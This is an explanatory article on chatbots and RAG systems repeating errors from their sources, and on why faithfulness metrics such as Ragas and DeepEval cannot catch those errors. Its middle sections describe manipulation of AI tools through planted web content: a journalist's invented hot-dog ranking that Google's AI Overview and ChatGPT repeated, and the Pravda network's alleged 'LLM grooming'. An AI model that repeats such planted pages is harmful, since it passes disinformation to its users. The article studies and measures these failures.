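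On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. NPR was fairly strict, counting an answer as a success only if it started accurately, analysed the story or its sources correctly and reached the right conclusion.

The AI summaries in search engines did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on a small number of summaries. Google responded that many of the "failed" answers still had useful context and links, and that people rarely make such searches.

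NPR also found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while summaries failed more often. But the test was lenient towards ordinary search, because a search engine passed if just one relevant link on its first page didn't uncritically repeat the story, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

NPR judged whether the answers were true, but not whether they matched their sources. A chatbot that accepts a false premise may be repeating an inaccurate page, or it may be going along with the question. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. This is consistent with repeating errors from those sources, but the questions Claude got wrong may also have had fewer good pages to cite.

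One of Meta AI's answers shows that answers can be hard to label. Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. It replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never ran such a story, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it.

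If Meta AI retrieved a page that presented the video as *Le Point*'s work, its answer was a propagated source error. If the page didn't mention the magazine, or identified the video as a fake, the attribution was a double failure. Attributing the misprinted dose to the leaflet makes that claim true, but attributing this story to *Le Point* adds a second false claim and lends the story the credibility of a real magazine.

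In the sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. That warning is accurate, but it concerns the number of soldiers and doesn't correct the false attribution. NPR did not count answers like this as debunking the story, which seems right because few people are likely to read that far.

### Did false answers double in a year?

In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the company reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Debunking improved too, as The Decoder pointed out. If every response was a false claim, a refusal or a debunk, the full picture looks like this:

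| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Didn't answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots gave more false answers and more good ones because they had stopped refusing to answer. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is less than a doubling. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent news but also exposes them to unreliable pages. This is plausible, and it would mean that some of the refusals were replaced by answers that repeat errors from sources. However, the questions that chatbots used to refuse may also have been the hardest ones.

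The 2026 failure rates aren't comparable with NewsGuard's 35%, because the audits tested different claims and counted different failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time, but it used pro-China claims and counted failures to debunk them. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, largely because they declined to answer, which NewsGuard's 35% doesn't include. NPR's failure rate of about a quarter comes from a different set of stories and includes muddled answers. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the drop from 35% to about 25% reflects progress, though there may well have been some.

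Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake content as they circulated. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, including one in which a chatbot called an AI-generated image of a Ryanair plane window real. This is a count rather than a rate, and a chatbot can misjudge an image without relying on a false document. Some models corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's article. If the article caused these corrections, the models could have made them by repeating a better source, without becoming more sceptical.

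### The hot dog champion

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easy it can be to plant a false source. Germain published a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. The post ranked Germain first, citing a win at an invented championship in South Dakota. A day later, according to the Miami Herald story, Google's AI Overview ranked Germain first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the victory. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT also repeated the false claim.

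This is an unusually pure example of a propagated source error. The error appeared in the models' answers too quickly for new training to be a likely cause, so the post almost certainly reached the models through search.

Google replied that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam, and that most examples like this are "unrealistic searches". The second point has some merit, since Gizmodo notes that Google's search trend for the topic is a flat line, so Germain's page had almost no competition. A false claim about a widely covered topic, such as who won the Olympic 100 metres, would presumably have been less successful.

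But good pages are scarce for some searches. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as ones impersonating real retailers, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. When the chatbots showed such a site, they recommended it in 57% of answers and warned the shopper away in only 9%. Smaller brands seemed to be affected most, as you'd expect if they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

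### Planted pages or missing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the people who plant false pages or the lack of good ones. The argument centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and other sources. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). This tactic became known as "LLM grooming". NewsGuard agreed a month later, accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots (quoted in Meduza, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, 2025). In NewsGuard's test, chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

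Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Britain and four times from Switzerland, and collected 416 answers.

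Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support the claim. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. So most of the false answers weren't visibly copied from Pravda. Most answers that cited Pravda didn't endorse the claim, but about a third of these still presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a made-up story more credit than it deserves.

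Alyukov and colleagues think data voids, topics with few reliable pages, explain the citations better than grooming does. All 34 citations came from narrow questions, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia that closely matched a Pravda story. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

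That argument has a gap, because someone planting false pages would do best to choose topics that nobody else covers, which would produce exactly this pattern. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this purpose. An article in Lawfare also describes how propaganda exploits voids, and describes some of the planting as deliberate. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that data voids can be artificial. They also used only 13 questions, in English, on a single day, so the low rates could change with different questions.

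The two explanations are compatible, since a planted page misleads AI tools when it fills a void, as Germain's post did. The Harvard study does cast doubt on the stronger idea that volume alone lets propagandists override good coverage of well-known subjects. NPR's interview with Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, also casts doubt on this idea. In a working paper, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

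## Why do common hallucination scores miss a wrong source?

Developers test their own RAG systems much as the auditors tested Google's AI Overviews, by comparing each claim with the retrieved text. On the usual score, an answer does better if it repeats errors in that text and worse if it adds true claims that aren't there. One version of the score gives a nearly perfect result even when there are no documents.

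### How the score works

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of documentation for a toolkit that tests RAG systems, describes a typical score in three steps:

1. List all the claims in the answer.
2. Check whether each claim follows from the retrieved context.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

In the second step, a language model usually acts as the judge. A developer can instead use an entailment classifier, a smaller model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well the context supports a claim. Ragas supports one called HHEM-2.1-Open, from Vectara.

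In the documentation's example, the context describes Albert Einstein as a physicist born in Germany on 14 March 1879. The answer gives his birthplace as Germany and his birth date as 20 March 1879. The context supports the country but not the date, so the answer scores 1/2 = 0.5. If the context had the wrong date, 20 March, the same answer would score 1.0, and an answer with the correct date, 14 March, would score 0.5.

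The same thing happens with the painkiller leaflet that has a misprint (8 tablets a day instead of 4). "Take the tablets with food, up to 8 a day" contains two claims, and both are in the leaflet, so it scores 1.0. The safe answer, "Take the tablets with food, up to 4 a day", scores 0.5 because only its first claim is in the leaflet. A developer who used this score to choose between two models that gave these answers would pick the one that gave twice the correct dose.

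The score is working as intended. It checks the answer against its source, so it can only catch errors the answer introduces. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the leaflet really does contain an 8.

The usual wording makes the score easy to misread. Ragas describes it as measuring how "factually consistent" an answer is with the retrieved context, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses the same phrase and formula. Without the words "with the retrieved context", the score sounds like a measure of truth.

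### What the designers assume

People who build these checks know about this limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a more careful version of the method in *RT4CHART*. One model splits the answer into claims without seeing the context, so the context can't influence their wording. A judge then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence blocks of the context, and again with the whole context, and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless. A single contradicted or baseless claim flags the whole answer.

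On 408 answers from a re-annotated part of RAGTruth, RT4CHART found 72% of the answers with unfaithful claims, while Vectara's commercial detector found 27%. However, Vectara's detector raised no false alarms, while about 15% of the answers that RT4CHART flagged were faithful. Comparing an answer with its source is also hard for people. The original annotators had marked 86 unfaithful stretches of text in those answers, and the re-annotation found 865.

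Yet Yu and colleagues state that their method can miss errors that incorrect passages support, and that it can flag true statements as baseless. They chose this deliberately, and with good reason for some questions. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the company's documents are the best authority, and a model's memory of some other plan is useless. That reason applies much less to a drug dose, because a leaflet can contain the wrong dose.

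In an example from Yu and colleagues, a document names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe" and a model writes "John Doe". They count this as a hallucination and blame the model's familiarity with the usual placeholder name, and they may well be right. But if "Joe" was a typing error in the document, the model corrected it, and the answer would still be labelled a hallucination.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) state the assumption more explicitly in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They introduce TRIVIA+, a collection of RAG answers with human faithfulness labels for each sentence, and write that unfaithfulness also covers factual errors, "assuming accurate context".

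With that assumption, the reasoning is sound. If everything in the context R is true, then any claim that R supports should be true as well. So a false claim can't have support:

if R is accurate and c is false, then R ⊭ c

Suppose R ⊭ c for every false claim c, meaning that the source R doesn't give sufficient evidence for any false claim. Every false claim would then be unfaithful, and a faithfulness check with a perfect judge would catch all of them. But one wrong sentence in R breaks this rule, because R then supports at least one false claim.

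Chen and colleagues may have collected some answers that faithfully repeat a wrong source. To find likely hallucinations, they kept questions for which a large commercial model's answer shared very little wording with the dataset's reference answer. An answer that repeats a wrong web page would often pass this filter because it differs from the correct reference. The annotators would then compare it with the page and label it faithful.

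### A near-perfect score with no documents

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 medical research questions. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged them, using the DeepEval evaluation toolkit. The baseline was the same system run without passages.

| | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
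|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system with no retrieved context got the highest faithfulness score because of how DeepEval defines that score. According to Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, a claim counts as "truthful" if it doesn't contradict any facts in the retrieved context. With no context, there is nothing to contradict, so almost every claim passes.

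Ragas and DeepEval both call their score "faithfulness", but the two differ on claims that are absent from the context:

- Ragas counts a claim as faithful if R ⊨ c (the context supports it).
- DeepEval counts a claim as faithful unless R ⊨ ¬c (the context contradicts it).

An empty context neither supports nor contradicts any factual claim, so an answer full of facts should score 0 by the first rule and 1 by the second. Bal and Puhan describe the score as measuring whether the context supports every claim, which matches the first rule, but their tool applied the second.

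DeepEval has a setting that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, but it is off by default. A DeepEval help page on a related score for conversations says that correct facts missing from the documents count as unfaithful, but that doesn't follow from a rule about contradiction. Anyone who uses such a score should probably run it once with the documents removed.

Bal and Puhan conclude that faithfulness without a context is meaningless, and that developers should read it alongside other scores, such as answer relevancy. Checking relevancy would have exposed the problem here, because it was so low. It may have been low partly because the prompt told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents didn't contain enough information. But checking relevancy wouldn't expose a wrong document, because "Up to 8 tablets a day" is a relevant answer to a question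 about the maximum dose even if the dose is wrong.

The leaflet with the misprint, which doesn't mention alcohol or other products, shows how both rules treat different mistakes.

| Answer | Share of claims supported | Share of claims not contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| With food, up to 8 a day | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With food, up to 4 a day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With food, up to 8 a day, any amount of alcohol is fine | 0.67 | 1.0 |
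| With food, up to 4 a day, avoid other products with the same ingredient | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The third answer contains two dangerous errors, one from the leaflet and one that the model made up. It still scores higher under both rules than the fourth answer, which is entirely true, and it gets a perfect score under DeepEval's rule.

### True answers that count as hallucinations

The fourth answer scores low partly because it adds a true warning about other products. Valjakka and colleagues measured how much such additions interfere when someone uses a test of support to find false answers.

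Three small models each answered the same 300 questions from three public datasets, which gave 900 answers. One person labelled all 900 for truth, and a second person labelled 300 of them as a check. Seven language models then judged the same answers against the short reference answers in the datasets.

Valjakka and colleagues define two labels, where 1 means "hallucination", a is the answer and R is the reference:

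- **Faithfulness:** y = 1 if at least one claim c in a has R ⊭ c. The reference doesn't support the claim.
- **Truth:** y = 1 if at least one claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is both verifiable and false. The reference contradicts the claim, or the claim is a specific detail, such as a date or a name, that is wrong.

The two labels usually match. If the question is about the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", the answer "Lyon" is a hallucination by both labels and "Paris" is not. "Paris, founded in 1887" is also a hallucination by both, because the date is false and isn't in the reference. The labels differ when an answer adds something true that isn't in the reference. If the question is about the colour of a clear sky and the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination by the first label but not by the second.

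To compare the judges with the human labels, Valjakka and colleagues used Cohen's kappa (κ). Two people who label answers at random will agree on some of them by luck, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two human annotators agreed on 90.3% of the answers they both labelled. This gives a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

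GPT-5.4 did far worse on the 300 answers that the model Mistral-7B wrote. Its prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that contradicts the reference or isn't supported by it, and excluded outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, while the human annotator flagged 153, or 51%.

The two agreed on 156 answers (the 153 that both flagged and the 3 that both passed), which is 52%. But a judge that flags 99% of answers at random would agree with the human about 51% of the time:

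0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49 ≈ 0.51

So kappa is (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.02, which means GPT-5.4's labels matched whether the answers were true only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Valjakka and colleagues then used a prompt that asked the judges to assess truth. It told them to distinguish information missing from the reference from information the reference contradicts, and not to count correct extra details as hallucinations. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human rose to 81%, and its kappa to 0.62. The table shows four of the judges' results on the Mistral answers and how they changed from the support prompt to the truth prompt.

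| Judge | Kappa | Good answers flagged, of 147 | Bad answers missed, of 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 → 0.62 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 → 0.63 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 → 0.22 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

Calling GPT-5.4's 144 flags "errors" is a little unfair, because the prompt was about support. GPT-5.4 probably applied it more literally than Claude Opus 4.7, which seems to have left many true additions unflagged, but Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two differ. A developer who replaces GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge could see the measured hallucination rate roughly halve, even with the same prompt and the same answers.

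The truth prompt was also longer and more detailed than the support prompt, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers wrote a detailed support prompt and a short truth prompt and tested all four prompts on GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, the two truth prompts reached kappas of 0.71 and 0.74, and the two support prompts 0.41 and 0.31, so the question in the prompt mattered much more than the prompt's length. In another test, they removed the extra material from answers before GPT-5-mini judged them for support, and the share of good answers it flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

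Simpler methods had similar trouble. An entailment classifier with the usual cutoff of 0.5 reached a kappa of only 0.03 to 0.05, and nearly all of its mistakes were good answers flagged as bad. Some earlier studies counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 or 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. For the answers here, cutoffs between 0.03 and 0.07 agreed best with the human. Answers in the earlier studies may have been shorter and closer to the references, but a cutoff chosen for one dataset needs to be checked before it is used on another.

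These numbers don't carry over directly to RAG, because the reference here is a short answer, often just a name, that leaves out nearly any extra detail. A retrieved page contains far more, so true details missing from the source should make up a smaller share of a typical RAG answer. Valjakka and colleagues also note that faithfulness is often the right measure for RAG. But RAG answers can be long, and even with the truth prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human on 18% to 19% of the longer complete answers, compared with 4% to 5% of the shortest.

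The truth prompt also misses a wrong source. Under its instructions, the judge first checks whether the answer matches the reference. If the reference is the misprinted "8" and the model answers "8", the answer matches and adds nothing, so the judge should pass it. If the model answers "4", the judge is supposed to label it a hallucination because it conflicts with the reference. The formula for the truth label would catch the "8", a specific false number, but only if someone checks a claim that the reference already supports. The human annotators looked up only the claims that the reference couldn't settle.

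### One label for two failures

Some evaluations do ask about both faithfulness and truth but allow only one answer. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, searched for natural rewordings of exam questions that lead models to make mistakes. Their judge had to choose a single label for each response:

- "Factuality", if the response contains false information
- "Faithfulness", if it contradicts or misrepresents the user's input or a source
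- "Other", for problems such as ambiguity
- "None"

An answer that is both unfaithful and false fits the first two descriptions, so the judge has to leave one out. In one example, a model was asked, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" It chose 8 and explained that doubling 8 gives 24. Liang and colleagues present this as a factuality hallucination, and the arithmetic is false. But the answer also contradicts the question, which makes p equal to 12.

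This matters little in their study, because the exam questions came without documents and they mainly wanted to know whether the model had made an error. It would matter more if someone used the same prompt for RAG. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 10 are only false, 10 are only unfaithful and 10 are both, so 20 are false and 20 are unfaithful. A judge that chooses "factuality" when both apply will report 20 false and 10 unfaithful, and a judge that chooses "faithfulness" will report the reverse.

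A developer who changed judges could therefore conclude that the system had become more truthful and less faithful, even though the answers were identical. The developer also couldn't tell how many answers failed both ways, because both judges report 30 faulty answers and neither reports any overlap. Some evaluations collect two separate yes-or-no labels, which make the overlap easy to calculate: 20 + 20 − 30 = 10.

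### What public leaderboards measure

Developers often choose a model by its place on a public leaderboard, and one of the best known is Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. Vectara asks each model to summarize each article in a set. Its detector, a commercial version of the classifier that Ragas offers, scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

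The resulting "hallucination rate" measures only agreement with the article. How much this affects the rankings depends on how many articles contain mistakes, which outsiders can't check because Vectara keeps the articles private. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a directory entry, the leaderboard used more than 7,700 articles at the last update in May 2026, and the results apply only to summaries.

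A newer leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), uses Vectara's FaithJudge to test question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. FaithJudge draws on human-labelled examples of hallucinations, which should make it better at spotting departures from the source, but it still doesn't test whether the source is right.

Google's FACTS leaderboard has a broader aim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes four tests:

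| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Answer from a supplied document |
| Parametric | Answer factual questions from memory |
| Search | Find information with a search tool and answer from it |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about an image |

The overall score is the average of the four. When Google launched the suite in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall with 68.8. It scored 69.0 on Grounding.

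FACTS measures both faithfulness and truth, but on different questions, so no single answer is labeled for both. Even if a model does well at answering from documents and at answering from memory, those two scores and their average don't show what it does when a document contradicts something it remembers correctly. Comparing the Grounding score with the score on Google DeepMind's SimpleQA Verified, the shorter, checked version of SimpleQA that models answer from memory, has the same problem.

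The Search test comes closest to detecting a wrong source. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as a test of whether a model can retrieve information and combine it correctly, and the score measures accuracy. A model would presumably lose a point for repeating a false web page, but it would lose the same point for misreading a correct one, so a developer can't tell from the score whether to look for better sources or a better model.

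## How can an evaluation measure faithfulness and truth together?

To find out whether a system needs better sources or a better model, a developer can label every claim twice. One judge compares the claim with the retrieved text and looks nothing up. Another judge checks the claim against outside evidence, without seeing the retrieved text. The developer then counts the claims in all four combinations. For example, 1,000 claims might divide like this:

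| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 900 | 30 (propagated source errors) |
| Unsupported | 40 (true additions) | 30 (double failures) |

Here 93% of claims are supported and 94% are true. Those percentages are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 60 claims being both unsupported and false, so the developer has to report the four counts, not just the totals.

The counts also show where the false claims come from. The probability that a claim is false is a sum over the two rows (the vertical bar means "given that the claim is"):

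P(false) = P(supported) × P(false | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(false | unsupported)

0.06 = 0.93 × 0.032 + 0.07 × 0.429

An unsupported claim is about 13 times as likely to be false as a supported one, but there are so many more supported claims that they account for half of the false ones. Removing every unsupported claim would eliminate 30 false claims and 40 true ones, and leave the 30 propagated source errors in place.

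### RAGChecker

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, came close to filling in this table for eight RAG systems. They collected 4,162 questions in ten fields, including biomedicine and finance, each with a reference answer. Llama 3 70B split the systems' answers into claims and checked each claim against the retrieved passages and against the reference. Three of their measures are shares of all claims:

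- **Noise sensitivity:** incorrect claims that a retrieved passage supports.
- **Hallucination:** incorrect claims that no retrieved passage supports.
- **Self-knowledge:** correct claims that no retrieved passage supports.

The remaining cell is the total share of correct claims minus self-knowledge. The table shows the results for two models, each tested with a retriever that matches exact words (BM25) and one that matches meanings (E5-Mistral).

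| System | Supported, correct | Supported, incorrect | Unsupported, correct | Unsupported, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BM25 | 57.6% | 30.3% | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4, E5-Mistral | 60.6% | 32.4% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, BM25 | 57.4% | 35.7% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, E5-Mistral | 59.8% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Ru and colleagues count a claim as "incorrect" if the reference answer doesn't support it, so a true detail that the reference leaves out also counts. If every incorrect claim were false, almost a third of GPT-4's claims would be errors repeated from a source, which is very unlikely.

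The paper's own results also suggest that many claims marked incorrect are true details missing from the reference answer. With E5-Mistral, 28.9% of GPT-4's claims were marked incorrect and came from passages that also contained part of the reference answer, while only 3.5% were marked incorrect and came from other passages. On-topic passages contain plenty of true details that a short reference omits, and they would have to be very unreliable to supply that many falsehoods. Counting the source errors would require checking those claims against outside evidence.

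The separate measures are still useful for comparing systems. Replacing BM25 with E5-Mistral as GPT-4's retriever raised its faithfulness from 87.9% to 92.9%. The share of incorrect claims with no support fell by 3 points, but the share of incorrect claims with support rose by 2.1 points. Ru and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they added instructions to be more faithful, use more of the relevant information and ignore noise. Faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6%, and noise sensitivity rose from 35.4% to 38.1%.

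The RAGChecker paper also compared various scores with people's preferences between 280 pairs of answers. The Ragas faithfulness score had a correlation of only 0.08 with people's judgments of which answer was more correct. RAGChecker's own measure reached 0.50, and the correlation between two human annotators' judgments was 0.64. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because RAGChecker uses the reference answer and the Ragas score doesn't. But it does show that a faithfulness score alone can reveal little about correctness.

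### FRANQ

Looking up every claim is slow. Fadeeva and colleagues developed FRANQ, a method that estimates the probability that a claim is true without any outside evidence. It uses the same sum over supported and unsupported claims:

1. AlignScore, a small model that compares texts, estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support the claim.
2. In case they do, FRANQ takes the probability that the language model gave to the claim's words with the passages in its prompt.
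3. In case they don't, FRANQ removes the passages and calculates how probable the model finds the same words from its training alone.
4. FRANQ weights the two estimates by the probability of support and adds them.

If the probability of support is 0.8, and the estimates are 0.95 with support and 0.6 without, the result is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. Because raw word probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy, the main version of FRANQ first adjusts them using a few hundred labelled claims. (For short answers, it replaces the word probabilities with measures of how much the model's answer varies when it answers repeatedly.)

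Some version of FRANQ beat the other methods in nearly every test, but it was still not accurate. On long answers from a small Llama model, where about 6% of claims were false, the main version scored 0.14 for picking out the false ones. A random ranking would score about 0.06 and a perfect one 1. That is good enough to decide which claims a person should check first, but not to fill in the four cells.

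In the most relevant test, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as changed dates and places. AlignScore's estimate of support could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, as you'd expect when the passages support the errors. FRANQ still worked fairly well, but only after they changed step 2 to use the model's confidence measured without the passages. A developer would need to suspect the sources already to make that change. And if the model learned the same error in training, its confidence won't reveal the error.

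### Studies that use both labels

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools that companies sell to lawyers. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. They graded each answer for correctness, and each correct answer for whether it was grounded in proper legal citations. This gave three outcomes:

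- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or an answer without proper citations.
- **Hallucinated:** a false statement, or a false assertion that a source supports a statement.

In 2024, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%, which leaves about 25% incomplete. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete.

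The "hallucinated" group combines errors that need different repairs. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, and the claim it cited the paragraph for is probably false too. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Many real older opinions support that answer, so if the tool retrieved one of them, it faithfully repeated law that was no longer valid. Magesh and colleagues didn't grade grounding for incorrect answers, so their rates can't separate these two kinds of error.

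The distinction also matters for the companies' advertising. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A wrong answer could still meet that promise if it linked to the real *Casey* opinion.

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic, and people labelled every answer for both factual and faithfulness hallucinations. GPT-5 did best on facts, with factual hallucinations in 25.15% of its answers and faithfulness hallucinations in 0.73%. Noon, a small Arabic model, did worst on both, with 85.01% and 13.30%. The factual rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that tend to make models hallucinate.

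However, "faithfulness" in HalluScore means faithfulness to the prompt, so an answer that misinterprets the question is unfaithful. The models had no documents, so they couldn't repeat a document's error. Alansari and Luqman also report the two rates separately. This matters little for GPT-5, where at most 6 answers can have both faults, but for Noon the number could be anywhere from 0 to 110.

### When the judges make mistakes

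Small errors by the judges can badly distort the counts in the small cells. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 claims, the support judge wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and the truth judge wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Suppose also that the support judge catches every unsupported claim, the truth judge catches every false one, and their mistakes are independent.

The 30 real double failures all stay in their cell. Three kinds of claim join them by mistake:

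- 900 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 4.5 claims that are supported and true
- 30 × 0.10 = 3 propagated source errors
- 40 × 0.05 = 2 true additions

On average, the developer would count 39.5 double failures. The other cells change as well:

| | Actual number | Number the judges report |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 900 | 769.5 |
| Propagated source errors | 30 | 67.5 |
| True additions | 40 | 123.5 |
| Double failures | 30 | 39.5 |

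The count of propagated source errors more than doubles, because 5% of a very large group of good claims is counted in a very small group of bad ones. The developer might then replace good documents.

If the judges' error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which comes from medical screening. For the support judge, let sensitivity be the share of supported claims that it passes and specificity the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Then

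actual share supported = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge marks 837 of 1,000 claims as supported. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 1, so the actual share of supported claims is 0.837 / 0.9 = 0.93. Agnoli and colleagues used this formula to correct for their classifier's errors in the audit of health overviews.

To recover all four cells, the developer applies the correction once for each judge:

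1. The truth judge passes 893 claims, of which the support judge passes 769.5. Dividing by 0.9 gives 855 supported claims, which leaves 38 unsupported.
2. The truth judge flags 107 claims, of which the support judge passes 67.5. Dividing by 0.9 gives 75 supported, which leaves 32 unsupported.
3. The truth judge passes only 95% of true claims, so there are 855 / 0.95 = 900 supported true claims and 38 / 0.95 = 40 unsupported true ones.
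4. There are 855 + 75 = 930 supported claims in total, so 30 of them are false. Of the 70 unsupported claims, 30 are false.

This recovers the original numbers exactly, but only because the example assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. The same obscure wording could confuse both judges. If the support judge also wrongly flagged every supported, true claim that the truth judge wrongly flags, the developer would count 80 double failures instead of 39.5, even though each judge's error rates would look the same. The correction would then give about −17 propagated source errors, which is impossible, so the developer could at least see that something was wrong.

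In the prompt that Fadeeva and colleagues published for their automatic labels, one model assigns the support and truth labels at once, with the retrieved passages in view. A persuasive passage could therefore affect the truth label too.

Compared with people's labels, the model's "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. People therefore rechecked every claim with one of those two labels, which raised overall accuracy for one model's answers from 78% to 91%. That was a sensible use of limited time, but they did not recheck the roughly 1,400 "true" labels. An error rate of 10% would mean around 140 of those were wrong, which is more than the roughly 100 false claims the finished dataset has for that model.

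A safer method is to have people relabel a random sample from each of the four cells, including the large one. The developer can then estimate how many claims belong in a different cell, without assuming anything about whether the judges' mistakes are related. The sample has to be fairly large, since even a 2% error rate among 900 claims would put 18 of them in the wrong cell.

### Did the document cause the error?

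An answer labeled "supported and false" shares an error with the document, but the model may not have got the error from there. To test whether it did, a developer can ask the same question with no document, with the original document, and with a corrected copy in which only the wrong fact has changed.

With the misprinted leaflet (8 tablets instead of 4), the answers might come out like this:

| No leaflet | Misprinted leaflet | Corrected leaflet | Likely explanation |
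|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | The misprint caused the error. |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | The model had already learned the wrong dose, but a correct leaflet fixes it. |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The model keeps its wrong prior answer, whatever the leaflet contains. |
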